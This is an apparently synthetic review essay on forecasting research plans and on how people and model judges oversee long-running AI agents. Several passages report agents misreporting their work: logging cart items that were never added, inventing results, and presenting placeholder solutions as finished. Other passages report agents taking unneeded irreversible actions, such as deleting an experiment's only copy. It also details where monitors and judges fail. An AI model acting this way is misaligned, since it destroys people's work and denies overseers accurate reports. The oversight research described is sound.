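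The judges were asked to find plans likely to succeed, not firms that would benefit most from a grant. The random draw let researchers also test whether the scores predicted benefit. After three years, the grants' effect did not differ clearly between high- and low-scoring firms. The judges had therefore identified neither the firms that would do well nor those that would benefit most.

Quality control had given no warning of this. A separate team re-marked 204 of the plans, and its average score was within 0.4 points of the original average. The team concluded that the marking could distinguish leading plans from less convincing ones, which may well have been true of the plans as documents. But two sets of markers can give the same average score while disagreeing about individual plans.

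### Mentors who could judge some industries

Experts did better with new ventures at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Scott, Shu and Lubynsky (2015), in *Are “Better” Ideas More Likely to Succeed?*, studied 652 ventures that joined a free mentoring service between 2005 and 2012. A staff member wrote a short, standardised summary of each idea and sent it to about 144 volunteer mentors, mostly experienced entrepreneurs and executives. Without meeting the founders, the mentors said whether they wanted to work with the venture, and an average of six per venture did.

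In 2014, between about two and nine years after each venture had joined, the researchers recorded whether it had reached regular sales, and 22% had. Most of the mentors had started or helped to build companies, so many had seen such a process through at least once. When the share of mentors interested in a venture was one standard deviation higher, its chance of reaching regular sales was about four percentage points higher. That is a modest effect, but the summaries were very short and most of the ideas were at an early stage.

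*Entrepreneurial Uncertainty and Expert Evaluation*, the published version of the study, covers 537 ventures and 251 experts. The experts could discriminate among ventures in hardware, energy, life sciences and medical devices, but not in consumer products, consumer web and mobile services, or business software.

Scott and colleagues suggest that a venture built on laboratory research or a patent usually ends up selling something close to its original idea. A web company can cheaply try one product after another, so the idea the mentors read about may not be the one that succeeds or fails. AI agents can also change course easily. If an agent rewrites the three-month programme after seeing the data in week three, even a careful judgment of the original plan may do little to help the supervisor predict the result.

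The prediction came mainly from mentors who had not specialised in the venture's industry. This doesn't show that outsiders are better judges, because a typical venture in the research-heavy industries had about 110 non-specialists and only 30 specialists, and the average of a larger group contains less random error.

Among the roughly 120 ventures that had raised money from professional investors, the mentors' interest no longer predicted success. Investors may already have removed the weak ideas, which would be another case of range restriction. Investors are also often wrong. Scott and colleagues cite figures showing that 55% of the American start-ups that received venture capital between 1985 and 2009 ended at a loss, while the best 6% produced half of the total gross return. A fund can prosper when most of its choices fail if it backs enough ventures to include a few of the best. The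 supervisor has computing time and staff for only one or two programmes, so she can't rely on a rare success to make up for the failures.

### Large projects and the wish to build them

For public works, researchers can compare the cost forecast when officials decided to build with the final cost. In 2002 the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg and two colleagues did this for 258 transport projects in 20 countries. Railways cost 45% more than forecast on average, bridges and tunnels 34% more, and roads 20% more. Almost nine in ten projects exceeded their forecasts, and the overruns had not shrunk in 70 years.

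Flyvbjerg later assembled a database of more than 16,000 projects of many kinds. In a 2023 book with Dan Gardner, he reported that only 8.5% met both their cost and time targets, and only 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits. Many such projects take most of a decade from approval to completion. Few officials will have seen several through, so most of these plans were probably beyond the experience of the people who approved them.

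Some of the overrun is probably an error of judgment, since even students predicting when they will finish their own theses are too optimistic. But cost forecasters often work for people who want the project built, and a low figure helps to get it approved. Flyvbjerg argues that deliberate understatement is common, because honest forecasters would have learned from 70 years of overruns.

That argument is plausible but not conclusive. The finance executives in the previous section received clear results every year and still learned slowly. Selection can also produce overruns even when every forecaster is honest. Suppose ten projects would each cost £100 million, and honest estimates of their costs have a standard deviation of £20 million. If officials build the project with the lowest estimate, that estimate will average about £69 million, and the project will overrun by about 45%. This is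 the optimizer's curse again, and it would persist as long as officials kept choosing by estimated cost.

Errors of judgment are easier to isolate when judges gain nothing from saying yes. The MIT service did not accept active professional investors as mentors, and it never told founders how many mentors were interested in their idea. NIH panels compare applications for a limited budget, so a reviewer achieves nothing by praising them all. Such reviewers can still favour friends or fashionable topics, but they have no general reason to approve. Their weak predictions are therefore better evidence about foresight than cost overruns. If a supervisor's promotion depends on starting ambitious programmes, a better forecasting method may not help, and somebody without a stake should make the forecast.

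### Predicting from similar projects

*Reference-class forecasting* is the standard remedy for optimistic plans. It grew out of work by Kahneman and Tversky in the 1970s, and Flyvbjerg turned it into a procedure for public works. The forecaster finds finished projects similar to the new one, works out how far their results differed from their plans, and places the new project within that range. The British government adopted a version for transport in 2004. For a railway, its guidance added 40% to the estimated cost to give an even chance of staying within budget, and 57% to give an 80% chance.

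The supervisor could do the same with 20 finished three-month programmes from other laboratories. Suppose 10 took at most 1.3 times as long as planned, 16 took at most 1.7 times as long, and 6 achieved their main aim. She should then expect a 50% chance of finishing her thirteen-week programme within 17 weeks and an 80% chance of finishing within 22. Her starting estimate of the chance that it achieves its main aim should be 30%, whatever she thinks of the proposal.

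The supervisor may have good reasons to think this proposal is better than most. Kahneman and Tversky's method allows for this by moving the estimate from the group's average towards her own, but only as far as her past accuracy justifies. If the group's average is 30%, her own estimate is 70% and her judgment deserves a weight of 0.2, the combined estimate is 30% + 0.2 × 40 points, or 38%. With a weight of 0.8 it would be 62%, and she might approve. A weight of 0.2 is close to the rough correlation calculated above for NIH panels across all applications.

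Some evidence suggests that the method works. In 2016 Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke compared it with standard project-management methods on data from real projects, and it gave the most accurate forecasts of both cost and duration. Forecasting these is a narrower task than predicting whether a project will be worthwhile. The method also improves calibration more than it helps distinguish between projects, since adding 40% to every railway's budget leaves the projects in the same order.

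The method is least useful when a plan has no precedent. Suppose an agent proposes a three-month programme. Human teams succeed with 30% of their three-month programmes, and the agent succeeds with 80% of its two-week projects, but neither record includes a three-month programme run by an agent. The human record includes delays that an agent would avoid and may lack mistakes that only an agent would make. The agent's record includes no choice whose consequences took seven weeks to appear. A supervisor who approves any plan with more than an even chance of success would reject the programme based on the human record and approve it based on the agent's, and she has no data on which record is the better predictor.

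## The same research plans judged before and after the work

Researchers check grant panels' scores of proposals against a different measure, such as citations. But in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), experts scored written proposals for AI research, other researchers carried them out, and experts then scored the finished projects on a very similar form. Some of the proposals came from an AI, so the first round of scoring closely resembles the supervisor's task.

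The proposals came from an earlier study by the same group. Human researchers wrote some of them, and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, wrote the rest. All of them described new ways to prompt a language model to reason better, show less social bias or resist misuse. Each proposal was supposed to describe work that would take no more than three months.

Forty-three researchers each chose preferred topics from a list of seven and completed a project based on a random idea from one of them, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it. Nineteen worked on human ideas and 24 on AI ideas. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours on the work, and each wrote a short paper. Another 58 experts, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the results. The 43 projects took about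 4,400 hours and cost roughly $114,000 in wages and bonuses, which helps explain why such studies are rare.

### What happened to the scores

The table shows average scores from 1 to 10 before and after the work.

| Measure | Human ideas | AI ideas | Extra fall for AI ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 | 1.04 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 | 1.84 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 | 1.83 |
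| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 | 1.35 |

On the later form, a 6 for effectiveness meant noticeable improvements over existing methods on some tests, and a 3 meant mostly no improvement. Reviewers had therefore expected the typical AI idea to work reasonably well, but its outcome was rated between mixed results and no improvement.

When each idea is counted as one data point, the AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on all four measures before the work. Afterwards they scored lower on all four, but none of those differences was significant. The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure. Si and colleagues also ran tests that counted each review separately, and in those the human ideas scored significantly higher after the work on every measure except novelty. But these tests overstate the certainty, because four or five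 reviews of one project are not independent evidence about human and AI ideas in general. The study shows that the AI ideas lost the advantage reviewers had seen in them, but not that they turned out worse than the human ideas.

The average effectiveness of the human ideas was within 0.05 points of what reviewers had expected, but the correlations between individual ideas' earlier and later scores suggest much less foresight.

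| Correlation, before and after | Novelty | Excitement | Effectiveness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ideas | −0.08 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| AI ideas | −0.02 | −0.32 | 0.17 | −0.09 |

For the human ideas, reviewers were right about the average effectiveness but showed almost no ability to tell which ideas would do better. Even the correlation of 0.17 for AI ideas is weak. If scores were normally distributed, the idea that scored higher before the work would also score higher afterward in about 55% of pairs, close to the 54% for NIH's better-scoring grants.

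These correlations are very imprecise, however. With 24 ideas, a correlation of 0.17 has a 95% interval from about −0.25 to 0.54, and the −0.32 for excitement is compatible with zero. Disagreement among reviewers also weakens any correlation. If half the variation in each set of averages were noise, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.3. The reviewers may have had some useful skill that a study this small could not detect.

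### What the first reviewers missed

To find out why the scores changed, Si and colleagues sorted the reviewers' comments by subject. Before the work, reviewers often assumed that a method would succeed and judged how interesting it would be if it did. One wrote, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper", and added that the method might well fail. A high excitement score therefore need not mean that the reviewer thought success was likely. But before the work, reviewers also rated how effective they expected each method to be, and for AI ideas that score fell by almost two points after the work was done.

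The first reviewers also rarely discussed the experimental design. After the work, reviewers noticed missing comparisons with existing methods, unusual measures of success, high computing costs and results that might not apply elsewhere. Many of these problems were visible in the proposals. One AI proposal relied on a dataset that did not exist, and another planned to study how language varies between social groups using data without the necessary labels. A careful reader could have found these two mistakes without predicting anything. The researchers fixed them during the work, so the mistakes probably explain little of the fall in scores.

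Other weaknesses appeared only in the results. An AI idea called "Empathetic Cascading Networks" performed barely better than asking the model to be empathetic. The supervisor could check on the first day that every dataset in her three-month programme exists, but that would not tell her whether the method would beat a simple alternative.

Six AI proposals also planned to have people, sometimes experts or native speakers, judge the outputs. This was too expensive, so the researchers used automatic scoring instead. One proposal had earned much of its excitement score from its planned study with native speakers, and a later reviewer criticised the project for lacking that study. Removing all six ideas changes the average fall in effectiveness for AI ideas only slightly, from 1.88 points to 1.92.

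### Other explanations for the fall

The two rounds used largely different reviewers, and the second group may have been stricter. Stricter reviewing would lower the scores of both human and AI ideas, so it can't explain why the AI ideas fell further. But it makes the stable human scores harder to interpret, because it could have offset a real rise in perceived quality.

The people carrying out AI ideas spent an average of 94 hours on them, compared with 113 for human ideas. Less effort could have produced weaker results, but reviewers later rated the two groups of projects almost equally for code quality and for how closely they followed the proposals. Of the 66 people who started, 23 dropped out, nearly all for personal reasons. One project ended because its idea was too vague to carry out.

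The AI ideas had also been through more selection. In the group's earlier study, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto had the agent generate 4,000 initial ideas per topic and used an automatic ranker to choose among them. If the ranker and the human reviewers both gave higher scores for the same superficial qualities, the chosen ideas' scores would have been inflated, an effect known as the optimizer's curse. Part of the gap might then come from choosing among thousands of ideas, and that part would appear even if people had written them. Whether the gap comes from selection or from AI authorship matters less to an overseer, because an agent can easily generate many plans and present only the one that looks best.

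Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, tested how well a judge can assess ideas from their text, using 26 pairs. Each pair contained the version that researchers had carried out and a rewrite that nobody had tested. A judge given only the text preferred the rewrite in ten pairs, and letting the judge search the literature did not prevent this. The judge therefore often did not recognise, from the text alone, the version that evidence had shaped. Its preferences were not necessarily mistakes, because some of the rewrites might have worked better.

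### Outcome bias

The later scores may be distorted too. *Outcome bias* is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when the outcome gives the judge no new information about the quality of the decision. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) demonstrated it by asking 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that killed 8% of patients. The students rated the choice 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. They knew the risks both times, and the physician's reasoning was the same.

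Taking results into account is often reasonable. If an overseer doesn't know what evidence a planner had, a failure is some sign that the evidence was poor. Results also help people estimate how likely similar decisions are to succeed in future. Baron and Hershey removed these reasons by giving the students all the relevant information that the physician had, and the students' ratings still differed by 0.70 points on average across the matched cases.

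Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, found the same effect when they repeated the heart-operation case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one result. People rated the decision 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations higher after a success than after a failure. Even those who said that results should not count rated it 0.64 standard deviations higher after a success.

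Research experts show a similar bias. Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (*The Null Result Penalty*, 2022) asked 480 economists to assess descriptions of studies that were identical except for the main result. When the study found no clear effect, the economists rated its quality 0.37 standard deviations lower, and journal editors were about as biased as doctoral students. In an earlier experiment by Emerson and colleagues, 210 reviewers at two medical journals each received one of two versions of an invented trial. According to Global Family Doctor's *Positive outcome bias in peer review of journal submissions*, reviewers found an average of 0.85 errors in the version that reported no difference between treatments and 0.41 in the version with a positive result. They also gave the identical methods sections lower marks in the no-difference version.

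Outcome bias can't easily explain the fall in effectiveness scores that Si and colleagues found, because those scores are supposed to reflect the results. But disappointing results don't make an idea less original, and the novelty scores of AI ideas also fell by about a point. Work published between the two rounds seems an unlikely cause, because it could also have made the human ideas look less new, and their novelty scores hardly changed. Changes in an idea's novelty and effectiveness scores had a correlation of 0.43. An outcome bias as large as the economists' would lower scores by about 0.65 points on the later novelty scale, more than half of the fall. Reviewers may also have judged originality better once they could read a full paper, and the study can't separate this explanation from outcome bias.

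This makes it hard to check an overseer's foresight against later opinions. If the three-month programme fails, a reviewer may conclude that the supervisor should have refused it, even if it had a good chance of success. Measured results, such as whether the new method beat the current one, are a safer standard than a second round of ratings.

### Whether length caused the errors

The projects could run for up to three months, about as long as the supervisor's programme, but contained only two and a half weeks of full-time work. The reviewers had probably carried out projects of that length themselves, since the later reviewers had published an average of 13.6 papers each and the first group came from a similar population. The study therefore doesn't show how well people judge plans longer than any they have carried out. All the projects also had the same time limit, so it can't show how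 error grows with length.

It does suggest, like the finance executives' forecasts, that experience with work of the same length is not enough. There is little reason to expect the supervisor, who lacks even that experience, to judge an unfamiliar method better than these reviewers did.

The result may not apply to other kinds of plan or to newer models. A prompting method takes little work to try and often makes little difference, whereas a larger programme may rest on better-understood steps. Newer models may produce better ideas or only more convincing proposals, and finding out which would require a second study of this kind.

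Experts did better in one later comparison. *HARPA* (2025) describes an AI system that bases its proposals on published research. Experts rated its proposals more feasible than those of an earlier system, and an automated research agent then completed 20 of them successfully, compared with 11 from the earlier system. The experts' ratings therefore agreed with the results, but the comparison covers only two groups of proposals, and judging whether an experiment can be run is easier than judging whether its method will beat the alternatives.

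Automation could make it much easier to test research plans by carrying them out. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), Si, Yang and colleagues had models propose hundreds of changes to the way small language models are trained, then implement and test them. In one of the two problems, each experiment had 25 minutes of training time. After ten rounds of search, the best change cut the time needed to reach a set performance from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, though the best human solution took 2.1. No experts scored the ideas beforehand, so the study does not measure how well people can judge plans in advance.

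### Predicting results without running the experiment

Other studies compare experts' predictions with measured results instead of later reviewers' opinions. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave experts descriptions of two competing AI research ideas and asked which had done better on most of a set of standard tests. The 25 experts worked in the relevant field, and most had published on the exact topic, so they had probably carried out similar projects. Each of the 45 pairs was judged by five experts, who each spent about nine minutes on it.

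The majority vote was right for 48.9% of the pairs, no better than a coin toss. Choosing the most accurate expert on each topic raised this to 60.0%, but Wen and colleagues identified those experts using the same questions, which favours people who were merely lucky. On average, an expert agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time. This is weak evidence of shared professional judgment, because five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority 69% of the time.

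A version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and given access to older papers, did better than people. It was right on 64.4% of the same 45 pairs and on 77% of a larger set of 1,585. Its lead over people was only seven pairs, so the comparison is less decisive than the percentages suggest. But the system was scored more strictly, earning a point only if it gave the same answer when the ideas appeared in the opposite order. Without the training, GPT-4.1 was right about half the time.

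Wen and colleagues also tested the system on 33 comparisons between newly executed, unpublished ideas and existing methods. Half of the ideas came from an AI. The system was right in 21 of the 33 comparisons (63.6%), which is not enough to rule out guessing. If most new ideas lost to the existing method, the system could also have raised its score simply by favoring the existing method.

The accuracy of a forecast depends on the question as well as the judge. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) describes a test in which people forecast 100 advances in AI research. They answered 73.0% of yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o, a 2024 model that is now well behind the best. Judging whether a field will achieve something may be easier than judging which of two unfamiliar methods is better. The participants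 also answered after many of the advances had happened. They skipped any they recognised, but knowing roughly where the field had gone could still have helped them.

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) reports a test in which participants saw two versions of a published summary, one with the real result and one with a changed result. The 171 experts chose the real one 63.4% of the time, and language models did so 81.4% of the time. Accuracy rose only to 66.2% among answers from people who rated themselves most expert on the question. However, the researchers who wrote each summary already knew the result when they described the background and methods. The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences containing the result, so they were using this context, and some of it may have hinted at the answer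 in a way that a plan written before the work could not.

Experts can sometimes tell which results they are able to predict. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, many of which required a number or a written answer. Experts were right about 20% of the time, and 15 models scored between 14% and 26%. The experts also rated how feasible it was to predict each result without doing the experiment, and they were right on about 5% of the questions they considered impossible to predict and about 80% of those they considered very feasible. The models' own ratings were almost unrelated to whether they were right.

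If accuracy was lowest on the questions that seemed impossible, at most about a fifth of the answers can have been in the most predictable group. Experts could therefore predict a minority of experiments well, and they knew roughly which ones. A supervisor who could likewise tell which parts of a programme were predictable could approve those with some confidence and ask for a trial of the rest. But these experts were judging single experiments in their own specialities, and it is unclear whether they could judge as well what is predictable in a chain of decisions longer than any they had followed.

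## People and models checking what long-running AI agents did

Once the three-month programme is under way, the supervisor can read the agent's trajectory as well as the proposal, and look for mistakes that have already happened. This should be easier than forecasting, but people miss many such mistakes even when the work took minutes and they could have done it themselves. The AI models that developers use to check other models' work also miss many.

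### People reviewing an agent's work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of twelve people each. All participants worked at a large technology company and had some experience with agents. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research agent that operates a web browser and displays its plan, a description of every action, summaries and screenshots.

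In the first study, participants gave the agent three everyday tasks at once and could edit its plan or take over the browser at any time. The table shows how often the result was wrong after both the agent and the participant had finished.

| Task | Completed attempts with a wrong result |
|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in an online shopping cart | 1 of 9 |
| Save every tuna appetizer on a recipe site to a file | 5 of 10 |
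| Compare the cost of annual passes and day tickets for a family visiting an aquarium | 10 of 12 |

In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. The participant whose pizza order went wrong had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items as added, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained two.

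In the second study, participants judged answers the agent had already produced, using one of three types of summary of its work. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each type was tested on different tasks, with only two wrong answers, so the tasks may explain part of the difference.

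For the final study, the researchers built a new interface around the checklist and tested it on twelve new people. Each person judged four answers with the original display and four with the new one, and half the answers in each set were wrong. The researchers asked them to spend about five minutes on each answer.

| Measure | Original display | New interface | Effect size (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
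| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% | 0.18 |
| Time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 |
| Time per answer, when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Confidence from 1 to 7, when people missed an error | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

The effect size, Hedges' g, is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

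The accuracy figures correspond to 35 and 37 correct judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, so the new one didn't help them catch more errors. The two extra correct judgments came entirely from rejecting fewer right answers. People were also surer of the answers they wrongly accepted with the new interface. These estimates are very uncertain because the study had so few people. The 95% interval for the effect on confidence runs from 0.01 to 1.88, and the one for the effect on the time taken to catch an error includes zero.

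### Why a sensible process misled people

In the second study especially, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. They had asked themselves whether they would have done the task the same way. That question tests the plan, but many of the errors were in carrying it out. For example, opening the recipe site, finding the appetizers and listing those with tuna is a good plan. In most of the failed attempts, the agent had the heading of the appetizer section on its screen but never scrolled down to read what was under it. A flowchart of the steps would look much the same whether or not the agent had scrolled down.

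A record of actions also leaves out what the agent didn't do, such as opening a better source. One participant said they were trusting the agent to have searched completely, because they could only check individual facts. The agent had assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, although the aquarium had separate prices for residents, and only two of the twelve participants noticed.

The researchers deliberately built another weakness into the new interface. It put a green tick next to a requirement if the agent's own record said the requirement was met, even when the record was wrong. Any real system that summarises an agent's account of itself would have the same problem. People also tended to check what was easy, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. This is consistent with Kahneman and Klein's view that confidence depends on how well the available information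 fits together.

Helping to plan an agent's work may not protect people from misplaced trust either. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a study by He and colleagues (2025), who found that involving users in planning did not lead them to trust an agent appropriately, that is, to accept its correct results and reject its wrong ones. A supervisor who helped to write the three-month programme may feel she knows it well without being any better at checking it.

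These participants had advantages that the supervisor lacks. The tasks were well within their experience, and the answers were on the web. Many people in the final study checked the agent by redoing the task themselves, which nobody can do for a three-month programme.

### Where the mistakes are

Rahman and colleagues studied 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science, and their step-by-step labels showed how mistakes cluster. Two people independently marked the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. The annotators judged each step by what the agent knew at the time, which should limit outcome bias. A language model then sorted the 6,967 mistakes in the software and computer-use runs into 78 types.

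Faulty reasoning and planning accounted for 46% of first mistakes but only 35% of all mistakes. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands, accounted for 24% of first mistakes and 45% of all mistakes. Most of the errors a reader notices in a log therefore likely result from something earlier and less visible, such as a false assumption about the task.

Overseers also can't rely on the end of the log to reveal a failure, because about 84% of the failed software and computer-use runs finished on a step that looked correct by itself. In about 43% of all failed runs, the annotators found no single decisive mistake, because the failure had built up gradually.

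A successful result can also hide serious harm. One agent ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. Weeks of computation were lost, but the run counted as solved because the project worked. A language model audited all the runs and flagged 65 unsafe actions. None was necessary for the task, and three-quarters were irreversible. More than half were in steps that human annotators had labelled correct, because the annotators were judging progress on the task.

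Such cases were rare. Between three and 14 solved runs out of roughly 1,150 (about 0.3% to 1.2%) included an irreversible, destructive action, depending on which of two models did the audit. An overseer could easily supervise twenty projects without seeing one. The audit also found agents that invented results or wrote placeholder solutions and presented them as finished work. They did this most often in open-ended, science-style tasks with no automatic check, and the supervisor's programme is that kind of task.

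### Automated judges and longer records

Few people can read hundreds of steps for every run, so developers increasingly ask another model to do it. Rahman and colleagues asked six models to find the first mistake in failed runs. The best model picked the exact step in 27% of software runs and 32% of computer-use runs. When answers within three steps of the mistake were counted as correct, the best scores were 49% and 54%. In the science runs, which averaged ten steps, the best model picked the exact step 63% of the time. The science runs differed from the others in subject as well as length, so this comparison can't show how much of the difference in accuracy is due to length.

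Deciding whether a run had failed at all was easier, but the models erred in opposite directions. On software runs, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the failures, but 39% of the runs it flagged were fine, while Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 32% of the failures. More capable models have since been released. A much smaller model that the researchers trained on the human labels located mistakes better than the large general models did, so the general models' poor performance at locating mistakes partly reflects a lack of suitable training.

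Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, tested the effect of length more directly. Their benchmark has 1,171 pairs of trajectories. In each pair, agents used tools to answer the same request, and a judge has to pick the better trajectory. The best judge averaged 70% across the benchmark's categories, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was fairly stable up to about 4,000 tokens (a token is a piece of text, on average somewhat shorter than a word). Beyond 32,000 tokens it dropped sharply, and several judges did worse than chance.

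That result warrants some caution because very few pairs can have exceeded 32,000 tokens. Even in the category with the longest records, trajectories averaged only about 6,500. The result also changes when length is measured in turns (messages and actions) instead of tokens.

| Turns | Accuracy of general models comparing two records | Accuracy of models that score each record separately |
|---|---|---|
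| 1–5 | 60.2% | 56.8% |
| 6–15 | 62.5% | 58.0% |
| 16–20 | 71.8% | 64.8% |
| 21–30 | 64.2% | 57.8% |
| 31 or more | 65.8% | 52.0% |

Neither column falls steadily. The general models did better on the longest conversations than on the shortest, which suggests that the amount of text may hurt their performance more than the number of steps. They also had to read both trajectories at once.

Some of the judges' errors should still become more common in long work. When a user changed a request halfway through, weaker judges often rewarded the agent for completing the original plan. Judges also tended to overlook a safety violation at the end of a long series of helpful steps. Such errors push every verdict in the same direction, so a judge that makes them can do worse than a coin flip.

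The correct answers in this benchmark come mostly from other models. A panel of models scored each trajectory, and the researchers kept only pairs for which a separate comparison matched the scores. Two people then judged a sample of 291 pairs and agreed well with each other. This makes the labels more believable, but if the panel and the judges being tested made the same mistake, it would count as a correct answer.

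### Nearly right

The correct answers in *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) depend much less on anyone's opinion. The researchers had people write pairs of closely related instructions and record themselves carrying out each one on a computer. They then swapped the two instructions, so that each recording showed competent work that didn't do what its new instruction asked. In one example, the instruction called for a logo with a triangle, but the recording showed somebody carefully drawing, colouring and exporting one with a pentagon. Reviewers confirmed that each of the 850 swapped recordings failed to follow its new instruction, and kept 523 of the original pairings as examples of success.

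The median example had 121 steps. On the harder part of the benchmark, the best judge was GPT-5.5 with tools for searching the record. It accepted 72% of the successful recordings and rejected 90% of the swapped ones, an average of 81%. Claude Opus 4.7 had a slightly lower average. It accepted more of the successes, 77%, but also accepted a quarter of the failures. The better choice for a laboratory depends on whether it loses more by rejecting good work or by accepting bad work.

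Tools for searching the record raised GPT-5.5's average from 69% to 81%, but a smaller model, Qwen 3.6 27B, did worse with them than when it received the whole record at once. Without the instruction, Qwen judged 98.9% of the recordings successful, whether or not they were. A judge could see the failures only by comparing the recordings closely with the request.

Judges had particular trouble with recordings in which the agent achieved the goal but also did something unwanted, such as posting an update to everyone in an organisation. The best judge rejected these recordings for the right reason only 24% of the time. It rejected others for the wrong reason, so it caught more than 24% of them, but a supervisor who acted on its explanations would often fix the wrong thing.

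The project also shows roughly how long careful human checking takes. The recordings averaged about twelve minutes and totaled 166 hours, and reviewers spent about 2,680 hours on them. The first pass alone took almost nine hours per hour of recording. Reviewers were also checking data quality, so judging success alone should be quicker. But at the rate of that first pass, one person would need about nine working weeks to review one week of work.

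Lù and colleagues tested only near misses by people. Agents also crash, get stuck in loops and drift from the task, and judges may find those failures easier or harder to detect.

### Choices that the user should know about

Often the supervisor needs to know which of the agent's many small decisions she would have wanted to make herself, rather than a verdict on the whole record. If the agent discards incomplete data in week three, it may do everything afterwards correctly and still answer a different question from the one she asked.

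Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built a benchmark called AgentMonBench to test whether models can find such decisions in software work. It has three parts of 100 examples each, with a different source of correct answers in each part:

- The researchers deleted requirements from a task's documentation, and the model had to find the choices in the code that the documentation no longer covered.
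- They changed the code so that it still passed its existing tests but no longer did what the documentation described. One such change replaced a test for exact matches with a test for similar meaning, which alters what a score measures.
- They took real conversations between programmers and agents and cut them off just before the user objected to something. The model had to find the decision that the user was about to object to.

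In the third part, none of the eight models, given the original record, pointed to any of the relevant evidence in more than 55% of the conversations. Three of the models averaged 67% in the shortest third of the conversations and 42% in the longest third. When the researchers first organised the record by what the user had asked for, what the agent did and how it responded, their average for the longest third rose to 53%. Longer conversations may have been harder for other reasons too, but the three models' average also fell with length in the other two parts.

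User feedback is a realistic standard for what people want to know, but it covers only what they notice. If a user discovers a bad choice months later, in a different conversation, or never, the record contains no objection to it. The data therefore include few, if any, of the decisions with delayed effects, which matter most in a long programme.

### The same judge with and without hindsight

In most of these studies, the judge sees a finished run. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* by asking the same models about the same action twice. They used a text simulation of a household, with tasks such as putting a heated mug on a table. When the models chose the actions themselves, they often put the mug down before heating it. One model, JEV, completed 71% of tasks with two independent goals but only 15% of tasks in which one goal had to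 be met before the other.

The researchers then took successful runs that had reached such a choice and asked whether the first action after it had helped. JEV gave an average score of 0.41 out of 1 when it could see only the record up to that action, and 0.59 when it could also see the rest of the run. All six models gave higher scores when they could see the rest of the run.

All of these runs succeeded, so part of the rise could be outcome bias, where a judge credits every step in a run that ended well. But in a wider set of complete records, JEV scored actions that achieved a goal 0.66 on average and actions that changed nothing 0.30, so it wasn't approving everything. This gap appeared only when JEV was asked whether each action had helped, and the scores were nearly the same when it was asked whether the task would succeed.

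This is unusually direct evidence that a judge can undervalue a useful step until they see what followed, because only the information shown to the judge changed. The evidence comes from models in short simulated tasks, where the consequences follow within a few steps. In week two of a three-month programme, the judge can't be shown the rest of the record because it doesn't exist yet.

### Oversight in daily use

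*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. The team gives agents such as Claude Code and Codex ordinary laboratory tasks, including running an analysis, drawing a plot and updating a results file. The team examines the outputs and logs afterwards, rather than watching the agents continuously, and asks whether a scientist would accept the method as well as the result.

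Some tasks looked complete until the team studied them more closely and found that an agent had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data, or that the team's own reference answer or instructions were flawed. Such flaws in the answer or instructions make oversight harder to measure, because a reviewer who disagrees with the official answer may be right.

Passi and Singh argue that an overseer needs to know what the system can do, see enough of its actions, have real control over it, and have the chance to intervene in time. A pause button, for example, is little help if the overseer can't tell when to press it. They also argue that very reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people become complacent. The fieldwork makes these claims plausible, but it doesn't measure how many errors the team missed.

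Companies can observe far more people, but in less detail. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people use Claude Code, the company's programming agent. New users let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action to letting the agent work and stepping in when something looks wrong.

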